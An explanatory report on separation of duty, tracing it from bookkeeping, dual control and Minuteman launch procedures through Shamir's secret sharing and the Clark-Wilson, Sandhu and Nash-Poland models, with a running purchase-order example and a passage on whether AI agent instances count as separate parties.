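# Separation of duty over sequences of actions, for people and for AI agents

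## What separation of duty requires, and the example used throughout

Separation of duty is a rule that divides the sensitive steps of a task among at least two parties, so that no single party can complete the task alone. A task is the set of steps that together complete one piece of business. Accountants, banks, public agencies and designers of computer systems all use the rule, sometimes under the names "segregation of duties" or "maker and checker". A common example is the purchase order. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that a person who both creates and approves orders can easily approve a phony one and keep the money. If different people must create and approve each order, they would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

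### Two orders and three employees

In the example used throughout this report, three employees of a small company, Ann, Bob and Carol, buy supplies. Every purchase takes three steps. Someone creates an order naming the goods, the supplier and the price; someone approves it; and someone pays. The employees have two orders to process, order 7 and order 8. The company's only rule about who does what is that whoever created an order may not approve it.

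Real purchasing involves more steps. *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (Botha and Eloff, 2001) describes a process in which a stock controller writes a requisition, a buyer turns it into an order, an accountant checks that there is money for it, and an accounts payable manager approves the order if it exceeds 10,000. Smaller orders go to the supplier without the manager's approval, so a dishonest buyer could avoid that check by splitting a large order into small ones. In Ann's company, somebody must approve every order, whatever its size, before anybody can pay it.

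### What the rule is for

Most accounts of separation of duty begin with fraud, which the rule makes harder but not impossible. Ann must find an accomplice, and approaching Bob is risky because he may report her. If Bob agrees, the rule no longer prevents the fraud. The audit agency of the US Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recognizes this limit in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The standards require managers in federal agencies to consider separating authority, custody and accounting (roughly, who decides, who holds the money and who keeps the books). GAO says this cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding the controls, because two or more employees may collude. Where an office has too few people to divide the work, GAO asks for alternative controls.

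A second person can also catch mistakes. Botha and Eloff include errors as well as fraud in the rule's objective, and *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024), a specification from the industry standards body OASIS, lists user errors together with conflicts of interest and the misuse of information. Suppose Ann types 100 boxes of paper where she meant 10. Bob, who did not type the number, may notice. Catching mistakes requires more of Bob than deterrence does. If he signs without reading, he may still deter Ann, who cannot be sure that he won't read this form, but he will not find her typing errors. He will also miss them if he tends to misread the form in the same way as Ann.

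Separation of duty also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password. An attacker who gets into Ann's account can create false orders in her name but needs a second account to approve them. (The attacker can approve order 8 if Bob created it, but order 8 is a genuine order.) Simon and Zurko trace the idea to the computer scientist Roger Needham, who remarked in 1973 that if a lock takes two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The same reasoning covers an insider who misuses her legitimate powers. In the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the US standards institute NIST aims its separation control at such misuse and asks organisations to consider all their systems when they write the policy. If Ann approves orders in the purchasing system and pays them through the bank's website, neither system has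 a record of both acts.

The remaining purpose is to establish who is accountable for a decision. When order 7 turns out badly, the company can ask Ann why she wanted the goods and Bob why he approved the order. Dividing the work can also blur responsibility, if Ann assumes that Bob will check the order and Bob assumes that Ann already has. Even then, the company can tell from the record who requested the order and who approved it, provided that the names lead back to the right people.

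### People, accounts and records

A user is a person who works with the system. A principal is an authenticated identity, such as the account "ann", to which the system attributes a request. One user may have several principals. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines the principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the "unit of accountability".

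An object is whatever an action affects, here order 7 or order 8. A permission, such as "create order" or "approve order", is the ability to perform a certain action on an object. Granting permissions person by person is tedious, so administrators assign users to roles, which are named sets of permissions such as "buyer" or "approver". A session is a period of use in which a user has some of their roles active, since people with several roles do not need all of them all the time. Botha and Eloff give the example of Tom, an accounts payable manager who is acting as a buyer. While Tom creates an order, his session should not include the permission to approve one.

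The enforcement program intercepts each request that a principal makes on an order and allows or denies it. A request names a principal, an action and an object, as in "ann, approve, order 7". The program must check every requested action, a requirement that Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) call "complete mediation" in *Principles of Computer System Design*. The location of the check also matters, because hiding the "approve" button from Ann achieves little if she can send the same request by other means. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may draw on, has an optional governed mode in which nobody may publish a version that they wrote themselves. It enforces this rule in the software layer that changes a document's status, rather than in the user interface.

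The last piece is the history, the record of which party performed which action on which object. Simon and Zurko picture it as a three-dimensional table of yes-or-no entries, whose dimensions are principals, actions and objects. If each employee has one account, the company's table has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 entries, all "no" on the first morning.

### Why a list of permissions cannot state the rule

The simplest enforcement program checks an access control list. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines this as a list of the principals that may have access to some object. A fuller version also gives the actions each principal may take. Ann, Bob and Carol are all competent to buy and to approve, so the company would like its list to give everyone every permission. Six requests then arrive in this order.

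| Request | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann creates order 7 | Allow | Anyone may create an order |
| 2. Ann approves order 7 | Deny | Ann created order 7 |
| 3. Bob creates order 8 | Allow | Anyone may create an order |
| 4. Ann approves order 8 | Allow | Bob created order 8 |
| 5. Bob approves order 7 | Allow | Ann created order 7 |
| 6. Carol pays order 7 | Allow | Bob has approved order 7 |

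In requests 2 and 4 Ann asks for the same action with the same permission, and the correct answers differ. Separate entries for the two orders, "no" for order 7 and "yes" for order 8, would give the right result on this particular morning. But if Bob had created order 7 and Ann order 8, the right entries would have been the other way round. A list that the administrator writes before anybody creates anything has one answer to "ann, approve, order 7". The rule needs two, one for each possible past. In symbols, a principal *p* may approve an object *o* only if

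*p* ≠ creator(*o*).

The request supplies *p* and *o*. The value of creator(*o*) depends on what has already happened, which a list of permissions cannot record. *ContextNest* states its publishing rule in the same form, with a function that returns the author of each version.

An administrator can prevent every violation by letting only Ann and Carol create orders and only Bob approve them, but this fixed list also forbids much of what the rule permits. With three people and three steps, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to staff one order. The same person creates and approves in 9 of them, so the rule permits the other 18. A fixed list is safe only if nobody has both permissions on that order. With three people, the least restrictive safe list has either two creators and one approver or one creator and two approvers. Either split gives 2 × 1 = 2 pairs of creator and approver, and 6 arrangements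 if any of the three may pay. A safe list therefore rules out at least 12 of the 18 permitted arrangements. If Bob is the only approver, the company also cannot approve any orders when he is ill.

Editing the list as events happen does work, for example by removing Ann from the approvers of order 7 the moment she creates it. But the rule is then contained in whatever edits the list, which has to respond to each action as it occurs. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) make the general point that policies of this kind need the rights of a principal or role to change dynamically, so changing the access configuration becomes part of the application's ordinary work.

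OASIS takes the more direct approach of keeping the history. XACML is a language for writing access policies, and a program that evaluates such policies has essentially no memory from one request to the next, so the specification has the enforcement program store the history. When an employee raises an order, the "permit" response includes an instruction to save a record of the order, the action and the employee's email address, along with labels that tie the record to a particular rule and transaction. The enforcement program must attach these records to every later request about that order. In the specification's sample policy, an approval fails if nobody has raised the order, if somebody has already approved it, or if the approver's address matches the raiser's. The approver must also be the head of the raiser's department. The enforcement program records only permitted actions, so it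 would not record Ann's failed attempt in request 2.

Such a record has to last beyond a single session. Ann may create order 7 on Monday, log out, and return on Friday with only her approver role active, so a check of Friday's session alone would find no conflict. OASIS notes that a task can run over days or weeks, and calls conflicting roles "only a proxy for conflicting actions". The five kinds of separation that researchers had named by the late 1990s differ largely in how much of the past they take into account. The problem arose early in practice. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a commercial separation policy that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time could not implement on their own.

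### Who counts as a party

The test *p* ≠ creator(*o*) compares names. Suppose Ann has a second account, "ann-admin", and uses it to approve the order she created as "ann". The names differ, so the enforcement program allows the request even though one person has done both steps. Simon and Zurko address this by grouping all the principals that belong to one user, so that the rule separates duties "between users, not just principals". The opposite fault occurs when several people share a principal, an arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder call a protection group. If Ann creates order 7 and Bob approves it, both through the account "purchasing", the program rejects the approval because both steps have the same name, although two people took part.

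A separation rule needs to compare parties. A party is whoever the rule counts as a single actor, however many accounts, sessions or agents they use. For people, identifying parties is mostly a matter of keeping good records, but not entirely. Botha and Eloff mention a rule that John and Jack, being brothers, should not approve each other's orders. Although the brothers are two people, the company may not want to rely on them to check each other.

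Software now makes some of these requests. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to its input. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a connection to the purchasing system. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents are harder to predict than older automation because a probabilistic model generates the plan as the work proceeds, whereas older software followed a fixed path. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, the instructions and other text it is working from. Many instances can share the same weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine how the model responds. A checker is the person, model or program that reviews or approves what another has produced.

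Suppose Ann asks an agent to restock the paper cupboard. The agent creates order 7. A second instance of the same model, with its own account, reviews and approves the order, and Carol pays. Has the company kept its rule?

If each account counts as a separate principal, the requirement has been met. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) recommends one identity per agent instance, together with checks on segregation of duties, so the history would show two principals. Counting by weights gives only one model, and if one copy misreads a price, the other may misread it too. If we count the people responsible, the answer depends on who set up the second instance. If Ann did, she may be responsible for both the order and its approval. If Bob did, two people are responsible, but perhaps neither has read the order.

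The question matters in practice because agents can already make purchases, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. When something goes wrong, investigators need to establish which system acted and under whose authority. Proposed tools include identifiers that distinguish different conversations with the same model, though the report says it is too early to judge whether any of these tools will work at scale. An identifier would show only that order 7 passed through two instances. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability, describes a hypothetical incident involving several copies of Anthropic's model Claude and asks whether they are all one agent, since they start out identical. Ann's company wrote "whoever created an order" with people in mind, and its rule does not settle whether the two instances count as one agent.

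## Before 1987: Two signatures, two keys and the two-person rule

The older ways of dividing work needed only paper, locks and keys. In divided bookkeeping, one employee handles the money and another keeps the accounts. Suppose Ann keeps the cash box and Bob keeps the ledger. If Ann takes 50 dollars, the box holds 50 dollars less than the ledger shows, and she cannot alter the ledger because Bob has it. If she did both jobs, she could hide the theft by entering a false expense of 50 dollars. The method does not catch Ann if she pockets a customer's cash payment and tells nobody about it, because the box and the ledger still agree.

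A bank pays a countersigned cheque only if two authorised people have signed it. This is an example of the two-person rule, also called dual control, which requires two authorised people to take part together in one act. The rule fails easily if people are careless. If Bob signs a book of blank cheques before he goes on holiday, Ann can spend the company's money alone until he comes back.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

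Nuclear weapons have a much more elaborate two-person rule. The Minuteman is an American land-based nuclear missile, and during the Cold War a crew of two officers in an underground control centre looked after ten of them. Only the president could authorise a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the crew at one centre, Delta One, would have carried out that order.

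1. A coded order arrives over a speaker. Both officers check that it is genuine by comparing its code with one from a sealed envelope. If one officer misreads the message or invents an order, the other's comparison should expose it.
2. The officers open a small red safe containing two launch keys. The safe has two locks and each officer can open only one, so neither can take the keys while the other is asleep. Each officer then puts one key into his or her own console.
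3. The commander reads out the launch codes, and the deputy checks and repeats each character. This catches slips in reading and hearing.
4. At the end of the countdown, the officers turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so an officer who has got hold of both keys, by theft or by force, cannot turn them together.
5. A second "vote" to launch comes from another control centre or from an airborne command post. This guards against two officers in one centre who have agreed to launch without an order.

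The keys have to turn at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once. Without the timing requirement, one officer could turn the first key, walk across the room and turn the second. Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018) that the Titan II, another American missile, had the same arrangement.

The locks mattered because one of the two officers was often asleep. Wilderman, in *Behind Blast Doors*, gives a retired missile officer's account of a 24-hour shift at Delta One. When a new crew arrived, the old crew took its locks off the red safe, and the officers inventoried the keys and documents. The deputy slept from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. and the commander from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m., so for 14 hours only one was awake. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which cover today's Minuteman III, still let one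 officer sleep at a time. But both must be awake, and able to detect an unauthorised act, whenever the container of authentication codes is unlocked, the blast door is unsecured or a visitor is in the centre (with a few exceptions for senior commanders).

Under the same rules, at least two control centres must normally monitor each missile and be able to inhibit its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start to inhibit it immediately. If only one centre has sent a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the others time to notice and stop it. This safeguard depends on another crew paying attention and intervening, whereas the two keys prevent a launch unless the second officer acts.

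### What the second person must be able to detect

The U.S. Air Force calls its rule the "two-person concept". *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) gives its purpose as to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The instruction it replaced, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), had the stronger wording that a lone individual "cannot perform" such an act. The newer wording is probably more realistic, because someone standing next to a technician may see a wrong move too late to stop it. The practice is older than these texts. The 1993 edition of *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* replaced a 1992 regulation, and Saltzer and Schroeder were already using the firing of nuclear weapons by two people as an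 example in 1975.

Under the 2020 instruction, each member of the two-person team must hold a certificate of personal reliability, have completed safety training, know the safety requirements of the task and have been assigned to it. Each must also be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. A guard who knows nothing about missile guidance could watch a technician sabotage a guidance set without noticing. Anyone who detects a wrong act must take immediate steps to stop it and must report it.

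The Air Force also has rules about who counts toward a team. An unqualified person may enter a restricted area only with an escort of two qualified people, so one technician and one visitor do not make a team. Two people with only interim certificates do not make a team either. Someone who controls entry to the area cannot form a team with someone inside it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not anybody did. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other if the job makes that unavoidable, provided that nobody gets an opportunity to tamper.

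### One act or several steps

The two-person rule and separation of duty both need two people, but they divide the work differently. Under the two-person rule, two people take part in one act. Under separation of duty, different people carry out different steps, possibly days apart. Ann can create order 7 on Monday and Bob can approve it on Friday without their ever meeting. (People do not use the names consistently. "Two-person review" of a software change usually means that one programmer writes the change and another approves it later.)

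Suppose the company pays for order 7 with a cheque that needs two signatures, and Ann, who created the order, signs the cheque with Carol. The bank can accept it without knowing who created the order, just as the launch switches respond to two keys turning now, whatever the officers did yesterday. If the company wanted to keep the creator of an order from signing the cheque, somebody would have to look up who created it. The company's separation rule therefore depends on a history, which a two-person rule can work without. This report's account of the formal study of such rules begins in 1987, when David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty part of a model of commercial security.

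The two cases also differ in what the second person sees and how much time they have. Carol watches the cheque being written but has only a moment to object. Bob can spend all week reviewing the order form, but he does not see how Ann chose the supplier.

Some U.S. Air Force procedures combine the rules. Before technicians test a missile's launch electronics, a two-person team must do a "last-look" inspection of the site, and nobody who prepared the site may be on that team. The inspectors check, among other things, that the technicians have disconnected the first stage's ignition cable and pinned the arming devices in a safe position. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, a team must inspect again, because the first inspection did not cover what that person did. Ann's company has the same problem if she can change the price on order 7 after Bob approves it. Its rule compares the creator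 with the approver, so it would not detect the change.

### Two keys in a computer

Saltzer and Schroeder brought the two-key idea into computer security as one of eight design principles. "Separation of privilege" holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that opens with a single key. Once the mechanism is locked, its owner can store the keys separately and make different parties responsible for them. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea was relevant to computers. Their everyday example is the safe-deposit box, for which the bank typically holds one key and the customer the other.

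The principle is broader than the two-person rule. Saltzer and Schroeder let individuals, organisations or "distinct programs" hold the keys, and they apply the principle whenever a computer checks two or more conditions before granting access. If a system requires both a password and a code from Ann's phone, Ann can meet both conditions alone. The second condition protects her account from someone who has stolen only her password, but it doesn't stop Ann from misusing the account herself.

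They also describe how a computer could require two users to agree before a file is changed. An ordinary list of permissions cannot express this rule, but a user could enforce it by writing a protected subsystem, a program that alone has direct access to the file and that others can call only at fixed entry points. Since every change has to go through this program, it can wait for the second user's agreement before making one. In 1975 only a few of the most advanced systems tried to let users build such programs.

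### Secret sharing

Organisations can also divide knowledge between people. The U.S. Air Force forbids any individual, or any one team of couriers or installers, to hold a combination of codes that reveals what is needed to launch a weapon. A bank can give half of a vault's combination to each of two employees, but knowing one half makes the whole easier to guess. An outsider faces 1,000,000 possibilities for a six-digit combination, while an employee who knows three of the digits faces only 1,000.

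In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them are enough to compute it, but any *k* − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. This is called a (*k*, *n*) threshold scheme.

He started from a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. For every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key for every group of five that leaves him out, so he carries 252 keys. A rule of two people out of three needs only three locks and two keys each, but the numbers grow quickly as the group gets larger.

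Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. For a two-out-of-three scheme the curve is a straight line, since two points fix a line and one point does not. Suppose the number that opens the company's safe is *D* = 9. The company picks a random slope, say 5, and computes

*q*(*x*) = 9 + 5*x*,

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. (Shamir's method uses a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of pieces.) Ann receives *q*(1) = 14, which leaves 3. Bob receives *q*(2) = 19, which leaves 8, and Carol receives *q*(3) = 24, which leaves 2.

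When Ann and Bob meet, they see the line rise from 3 to 8 in one step, so its slope is 5. Going back one step from Ann's point gives 3 − 5 = −2, and adding 11 gives the secret, 9. Either of them could do the same with Carol. Ann alone knows only that the line passes through 3 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 3; if it were 1, the slope would be 2. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the company picked the slope at random, Ann learns nothing about the secret from her point. A real scheme uses a far larger prime, because with only eleven possible secrets anyone could open the safe by trying them all.

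If Bob is away or loses his piece, Ann and Carol can still open the safe, but a thief who steals only one of their pieces cannot.

But the scheme only requires enough pieces, and nothing in a piece ties it to a person. If Ann copies Bob's piece from a note on his desk, she has two pieces and can open the safe alone. Shamir uses this property deliberately in an example about signing company cheques, where any three pieces produce a signature. Each executive gets one piece, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. The signing device in Shamir's example destroys its temporary copy of the signature key after use. Otherwise, two people who cooperated once could each keep the key and act alone from then on.

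The holders can also lie about their pieces. In *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters*, Tompa and Woll showed that Shamir's scheme is not secure against dishonest participants and that a small modification fixes this. In the company's example, Bob could announce 9 when his piece is really 8. Ann would then calculate a slope of 6 and the wrong secret, 8. Bob would calculate the right secret, because he knows his true piece and has heard hers.

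### What the rules assume about the second person

Placing the launch switches 12 feet apart is enough to require a second person, because one person cannot reach both at once. Distance does not matter in a threshold scheme, so the company needs another way to make sure that two pieces belong to two different people.

Requiring two people gives little protection if both want to do the same forbidden thing. Shamir had in mind "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". A bank and its customer fit that description reasonably well. Two missile officers have the same employer and the same orders, so the Air Force relies on screening both and involving a second crew.

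University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) records that Air Force Minuteman trainees went through 25 to 30 simulator sessions and had to show high proficiency in both the weapon system and the procedures for war orders. This training helps each officer notice the other's slips. But if their instructors taught them a faulty procedure, both officers could miss the fault.

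Finally, the second person must have a real chance to refuse. Launch officers carried pistols and had authority to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorised launch, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. An officer could use a pistol to stop a colleague, or to force the colleague to comply. The crew checked that a launch order was authentic, but had no say in whether a genuine order was wise. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

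Bob has a similar difficulty if Ann is his manager and decides his pay. It also matters how many people must agree. In a two-out-of-three scheme, Ann and Bob can open the safe even if Carol refuses. If the company requires all three pieces, each of them has a veto, but nobody can open the safe when one of them is ill.

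## 1987 to 1990: Commercial integrity rules and the first use of history

In the mid-1980s, the US standard for secure computers was the Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which dealt mainly with secrecy. A typical military system gives each document a label such as "secret" and each user a clearance, and checks one against the other before letting the user read the document. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that this emphasis did not serve businesses, whose main security problems are fraud and error. For example, Ann's company loses little if a competitor learns the price on order 7, but if Ann invents the order, the company loses the money even if nobody outside reads it.

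### Clark and Wilson's model

Clark and Wilson put two defences at the centre of commercial security: well-formed transactions and separation of duty. The first means that users may change important data only through programs that leave the data consistent. When Carol pays order 7, for example, the payment program either marks the order as paid and deducts the sum from the bank balance, or does neither. But the program cannot check whether the ordered paper arrived. Separation of duty is meant to fill this gap. Nash and Poland explain in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that a computer cannot normally check its records against the real world, so the business relies on the different people who handle each operation to keep the records true.

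The model has a name for each piece. A constrained data item is data whose integrity the system must protect, such as order 7. A transformation procedure is a program that somebody has certified to take such data from one valid state to another, such as "approve order". A triple links a user, a procedure and the data items on which that user may run it:

(Ann, approve, (order 7, order 8)).

The model has nine rules, and five of them matter here:

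- The system keeps a list of triples and runs a procedure only if some triple covers the user, the procedure and the data.
- Somebody must certify that the triples, taken together, separate duties properly.
- Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its triples, and that person may not run it. Otherwise an administrator could grant herself both halves of a task.
- The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a procedure.
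- Every procedure must write enough to a log for somebody to reconstruct what happened.

The log is a history. But when Ann asks to approve order 7, the system consults the triples and not the log.

Clark and Wilson also proposed choosing at random who performs a step, so that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance". Suppose Ann has bribed Bob but not Carol, and the company draws lots to decide which of the two approves each of her orders. A false order goes to Bob with probability 1/2, and five false orders all go to him with probability 1/32. With ten possible approvers and only Bob bribed, each false order would go to him with probability 1/10.

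The draw has to come after Ann has committed to an order. If she knows in advance who will approve it, she can save her false orders for Bob. If she can withdraw an order that went to Carol without anybody asking why, she can keep trying until Bob's name comes up.

### Why the triples stayed fixed

Triples can be changed over time. As with an access control list, an administrator could remove order 7 from Ann's triple as soon as Ann creates the order, but would have to do the same for every later order. Simon and Zurko observe that administrators had to keep the triples consistent with separation of duty by hand, which was difficult. Administrators therefore rarely repeated the work, and the triples ended up describing a fixed division of labour. The administrator also had to remember who had certified each procedure, because the model had no place to record it. In Ann's company, the administrator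 would probably fall back on the fixed list, with Bob as the only approver.

Clark and Wilson's own explanation was consistent with this, since they wrote that each user must be able to use only certain sets of programs. Nash and Poland call this restriction static separation. They suspect that the triples, which name individual users and data items, were closer than the explanation to what Clark and Wilson had seen in real businesses.

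Clark and Wilson's paper prompted two workshops, which Ruthberg and Polk (1989) describe in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*. Participants at the first, in October 1987, thought the model was a good beginning but not a sufficient foundation for an integrity policy, and Clark and Wilson later suggested calling it a "framework" instead. The 66 participants at the second, in January 1989, still wanted research on separation of duty and on how to implement the triples. They opposed writing an integrity counterpart to the Orange Book because they thought it was too early.

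### Sandhu's transaction control expressions

By then Ravi Sandhu, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, had a proposal that used history directly, based on paper forms. Everybody who handles a paper order signs it, so the form carries its own history, and Carol can see before she pays whether the same person wrote and approved it. A computer usually stores the order separately from the audit trail, the record of who did what. In *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, Sandhu (1988) attached to each object an expression that starts as a list of the steps people may take and becomes a record of who took them.

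Each term in the expression names a step and the role that may perform it, and a semicolon means that the next step must wait for this one. By default, a different user must perform every step. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all have the single role "employee". Order 7 then goes through these stages:

| Event | Expression attached to order 7 |
|---|---|
| Nobody has acted yet | create • employee; approve • employee; pay • employee |
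| Ann creates the order | create • Ann; approve • employee; pay • employee |
| Ann tries to approve it | No change, because the system refuses |
| Bob approves it | create • Ann; approve • Bob; pay • employee |
| Carol pays | create • Ann; approve • Bob; pay • Carol |

Ann has the right role and tries to approve at the right moment, but she can't approve the order because her name is already in its expression. Order 8 has its own expression, which begins "create • Bob", so Ann can approve that order. The two expressions give the correct answer to all six requests in the opening example, and no administrator has to edit anything.

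But the default is stricter than the company's rule. It allows only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign three people to the three steps, while the company permits 18. *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights* (Ammann and Sandhu, 1992) shows how to write the opposite requirement, that one person must perform two of the steps. In its purchase order example, a project leader requests goods, a clerk prepares the order and a purchasing manager approves it. The same project leader must then agree to the result before another clerk issues it. The mark "#x" after "project leader" in both steps means that the same person must perform them.

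If the company put "#x" on "create" and "pay", whoever created order 7 would have to pay for it, which gives another 6 arrangements. The last 6, in which the approver also pays, would need a third expression. The company's actual rule is looser than any of these, because Ann may pay for order 7 or let someone else do it.

Sandhu's notation also allows weighted approvals, as in

3: approve • manager=2, supervisor=1.

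The payment can go ahead once the approvals add up to at least 3. Three supervisors are enough, as are a manager and a supervisor, or two managers, whose approvals total 4. One manager cannot reach 3 alone, unlike the president in Shamir's cheque-signing example, who holds three pieces of the key. The colon lets the approvers act in any order. If the expression listed "approve" three times instead, the second supervisor would have to wait for the first.

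#### Objects that last

Order 7 is finished after three steps, but the company's bank account may receive thousands of payments. Requiring a different person for each would soon stop the business. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) therefore distinguishes transient objects, such as orders and vouchers, from persistent ones, such as accounts. The system keeps the full history of a transient object but only a short history of a persistent one, for example who opened and closed the account. It changes a persistent object only as a side effect of a step on a transient one, so Carol can take money out of the account only by paying an order that has been through its earlier steps.

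Sandhu noticed that some conflicts involve two objects. In his example, a supervisor named Dick should not approve cheques drawn on an account that he created. The system has to check who created the account as well as the cheque's history, which would not show the conflict because Dick has not acted on the cheque before.

#### Checking that a right is missing

When Ammann and Sandhu worked out how to implement the expressions, they found that existing access control models had no test for the absence of a mark. For order 7, the system also has to check that Bob does *not* have a certain mark, but these models only looked for rights that the user had. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended basing decisions on the rights a user has, because a system that grants access only when it finds a right fails safely if somebody forgets an entry.

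Ammann and Sandhu used a table with a row for each user and a column for each object. When Ann finishes creating order 7, the system writes the mark "created" in her cell for that order and in a separate cell for the order itself. Bob may start to approve only if the order's cell contains "created" and his own does not. When he starts, the system deletes the mark from the order's cell, so Carol cannot start a second approval at the same time. In Ammann and Sandhu's cheque example, the same precaution prevents two clerks from each issuing a cheque for one voucher.

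#### Programs that approve

Sandhu also considered the case where a program makes the decision, for example by checking that the supplier has delivered the goods and then approving the payment without asking anybody. He still wanted three programs to prepare, approve and issue the cheque, and a rule that no single programmer may modify all three. This applies the separation to the people who write, maintain and install the programs. He disagreed with some auditors, who argued that splitting the work into steps was pointless in this case and that it was enough to keep the programmer from using the program in production.

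His argument seems right but limited. If Ann could rewrite all three programs, she could make them pass a phony order without running them herself. But the rule only controls who may change the programs. If three honest programmers rely on the same faulty list of deliveries, all three programs will accept an order that never arrived.

Sandhu thought dynamic separation was easy enough to require in any system that claims to protect data integrity. He noted with surprise that Clark and Wilson considered it very difficult and thought it should be at most an optional feature of any official criteria.

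### A banking device that broke the rules

Nash and Poland tested the models against the RGL250, a battery-powered, hand-held unit from Racal-Guardata that banks were already using to protect payment instructions. A clerk typed in the instruction, and two authorising officers read it on the screen and approved it. The unit then calculated an eight-digit code from the instruction and a secret key. The receiving branch could recalculate the code and compare it with the one sent to detect whether anyone had changed the amount on the way, even if the message came by telex or telephone.

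The unit could register up to twelve officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Every instruction needed one officer from each team, in either order. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team. Nash and Poland saw this as a case of Clark and Wilson's defence against collusion. If each team had six members and the managers drew one from each by lot, a dishonest Green and a dishonest Yellow would be on duty together on one day in 36. With two from each team, it would be one day in 9 (2/6 × 2/6). But the managers chose the officers themselves, and if they followed a pattern, the dishonest pair could wait for a day when both were on duty.

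Several thousand units were in use, and banks' internal and external auditors accepted them. Yet the RGL250 failed even the Orange Book's class C1 and broke Clark and Wilson's rule on authenticating users, because clerks did not have to log in. The banks sensibly explained that it did not matter which clerk had typed an entry, because the officers were responsible for its accuracy. Sandhu's notation also could not describe the unit without an extension, because it could not represent a step to which no separation rule applies.

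The manufacturer suggested that in small branches a manager could also serve as an authorising officer. The bank would give that person two identities on the unit, which would treat each identity as a separate person. Nash and Poland assumed that some banks accepted this because, with adequate outside controls, nobody in such a small office could hide an improper switch between the roles. The unit cannot detect such a switch, so this safeguard depends on colleagues noticing it.

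### Invoices and the object-based rule

The RGL250's two teams were fixed, so the unit did not need a history to keep Greens and Yellows apart. Nash and Poland argued for using history with an example from ordinary office work, in which a purchasing department handles each invoice in three steps. On paper, a clerk enters the invoice, a purchasing officer verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and a supervisor authorises payment.

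Real offices are more flexible. An idle purchasing officer will enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a particularly complicated one. But a clerk never authorises payments, and the purchasing officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

In 1988 Theodore Lee had argued that Orange Book-style labels could enforce Clark and Wilson's rules if each procedure had a label listing the roles that may run it. Nash and Poland used the invoices to show why this fails. If officers may sometimes enter invoices, the labels on both "enter" and "verify" must include "officer", so any officer can enter and verify the same invoice. Lee's labels could prevent this only by barring all officers from entering invoices, when it would be enough to require that a different officer verify each one. Another proposal, by W. R. Shockley, checked the individual user at the start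 of each transaction and could have handled the case. Nash and Poland replied that such a check would be a new mechanism on top of the labels, which was what Clark and Wilson had asked for.

Their own rule has two conditions. A user may run a procedure on a data item if the user has authorisation for that type of procedure on that item, and has run no other procedure on it. They called this object-based separation of duty. In terms of the history, a user *p* who has the necessary permission may perform action *a* on object *o* only if

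the history contains no entry (*p*, *b*, *o*) for any action *b* other than *a*.

(The Chinese Wall rule, another policy that depends on history, dates from 1989.)

To enforce the rule, Nash and Poland gave every object a label with one space for each type of action. The label on order 7 would have spaces for "create", "approve" and "pay". Each space starts with the marker "not yet executed", or "not permitted" if that action can never apply to the object. When Ann creates the order, her user name replaces the marker in the "create" space. If she then asks to approve it, the program finds her name in another space and refuses. The check is quick because a business has few types of transaction and the program reads only one label.

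The label can also handle changes after approval. If Ann changes the price on order 7 after Bob has approved it, the system can put "not yet executed" back under "approve", and somebody must approve the new price before Carol can pay. But somebody has to decide which changes cancel which steps. Nash and Poland warn that designers must clearly understand how the transactions depend on each other, or an unusual but valid label may let through a step that should wait.

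### The lunch-break problem

Separation rules are hardest to follow when few people are around. Suppose Bob has created order 8, and at lunchtime he is the only person in the office who may approve orders. Carol is there too, but she may only create them. If the system makes them wait for someone else to approve order 8, Nash and Poland expect people to break the rules, for example by borrowing each other's passwords.

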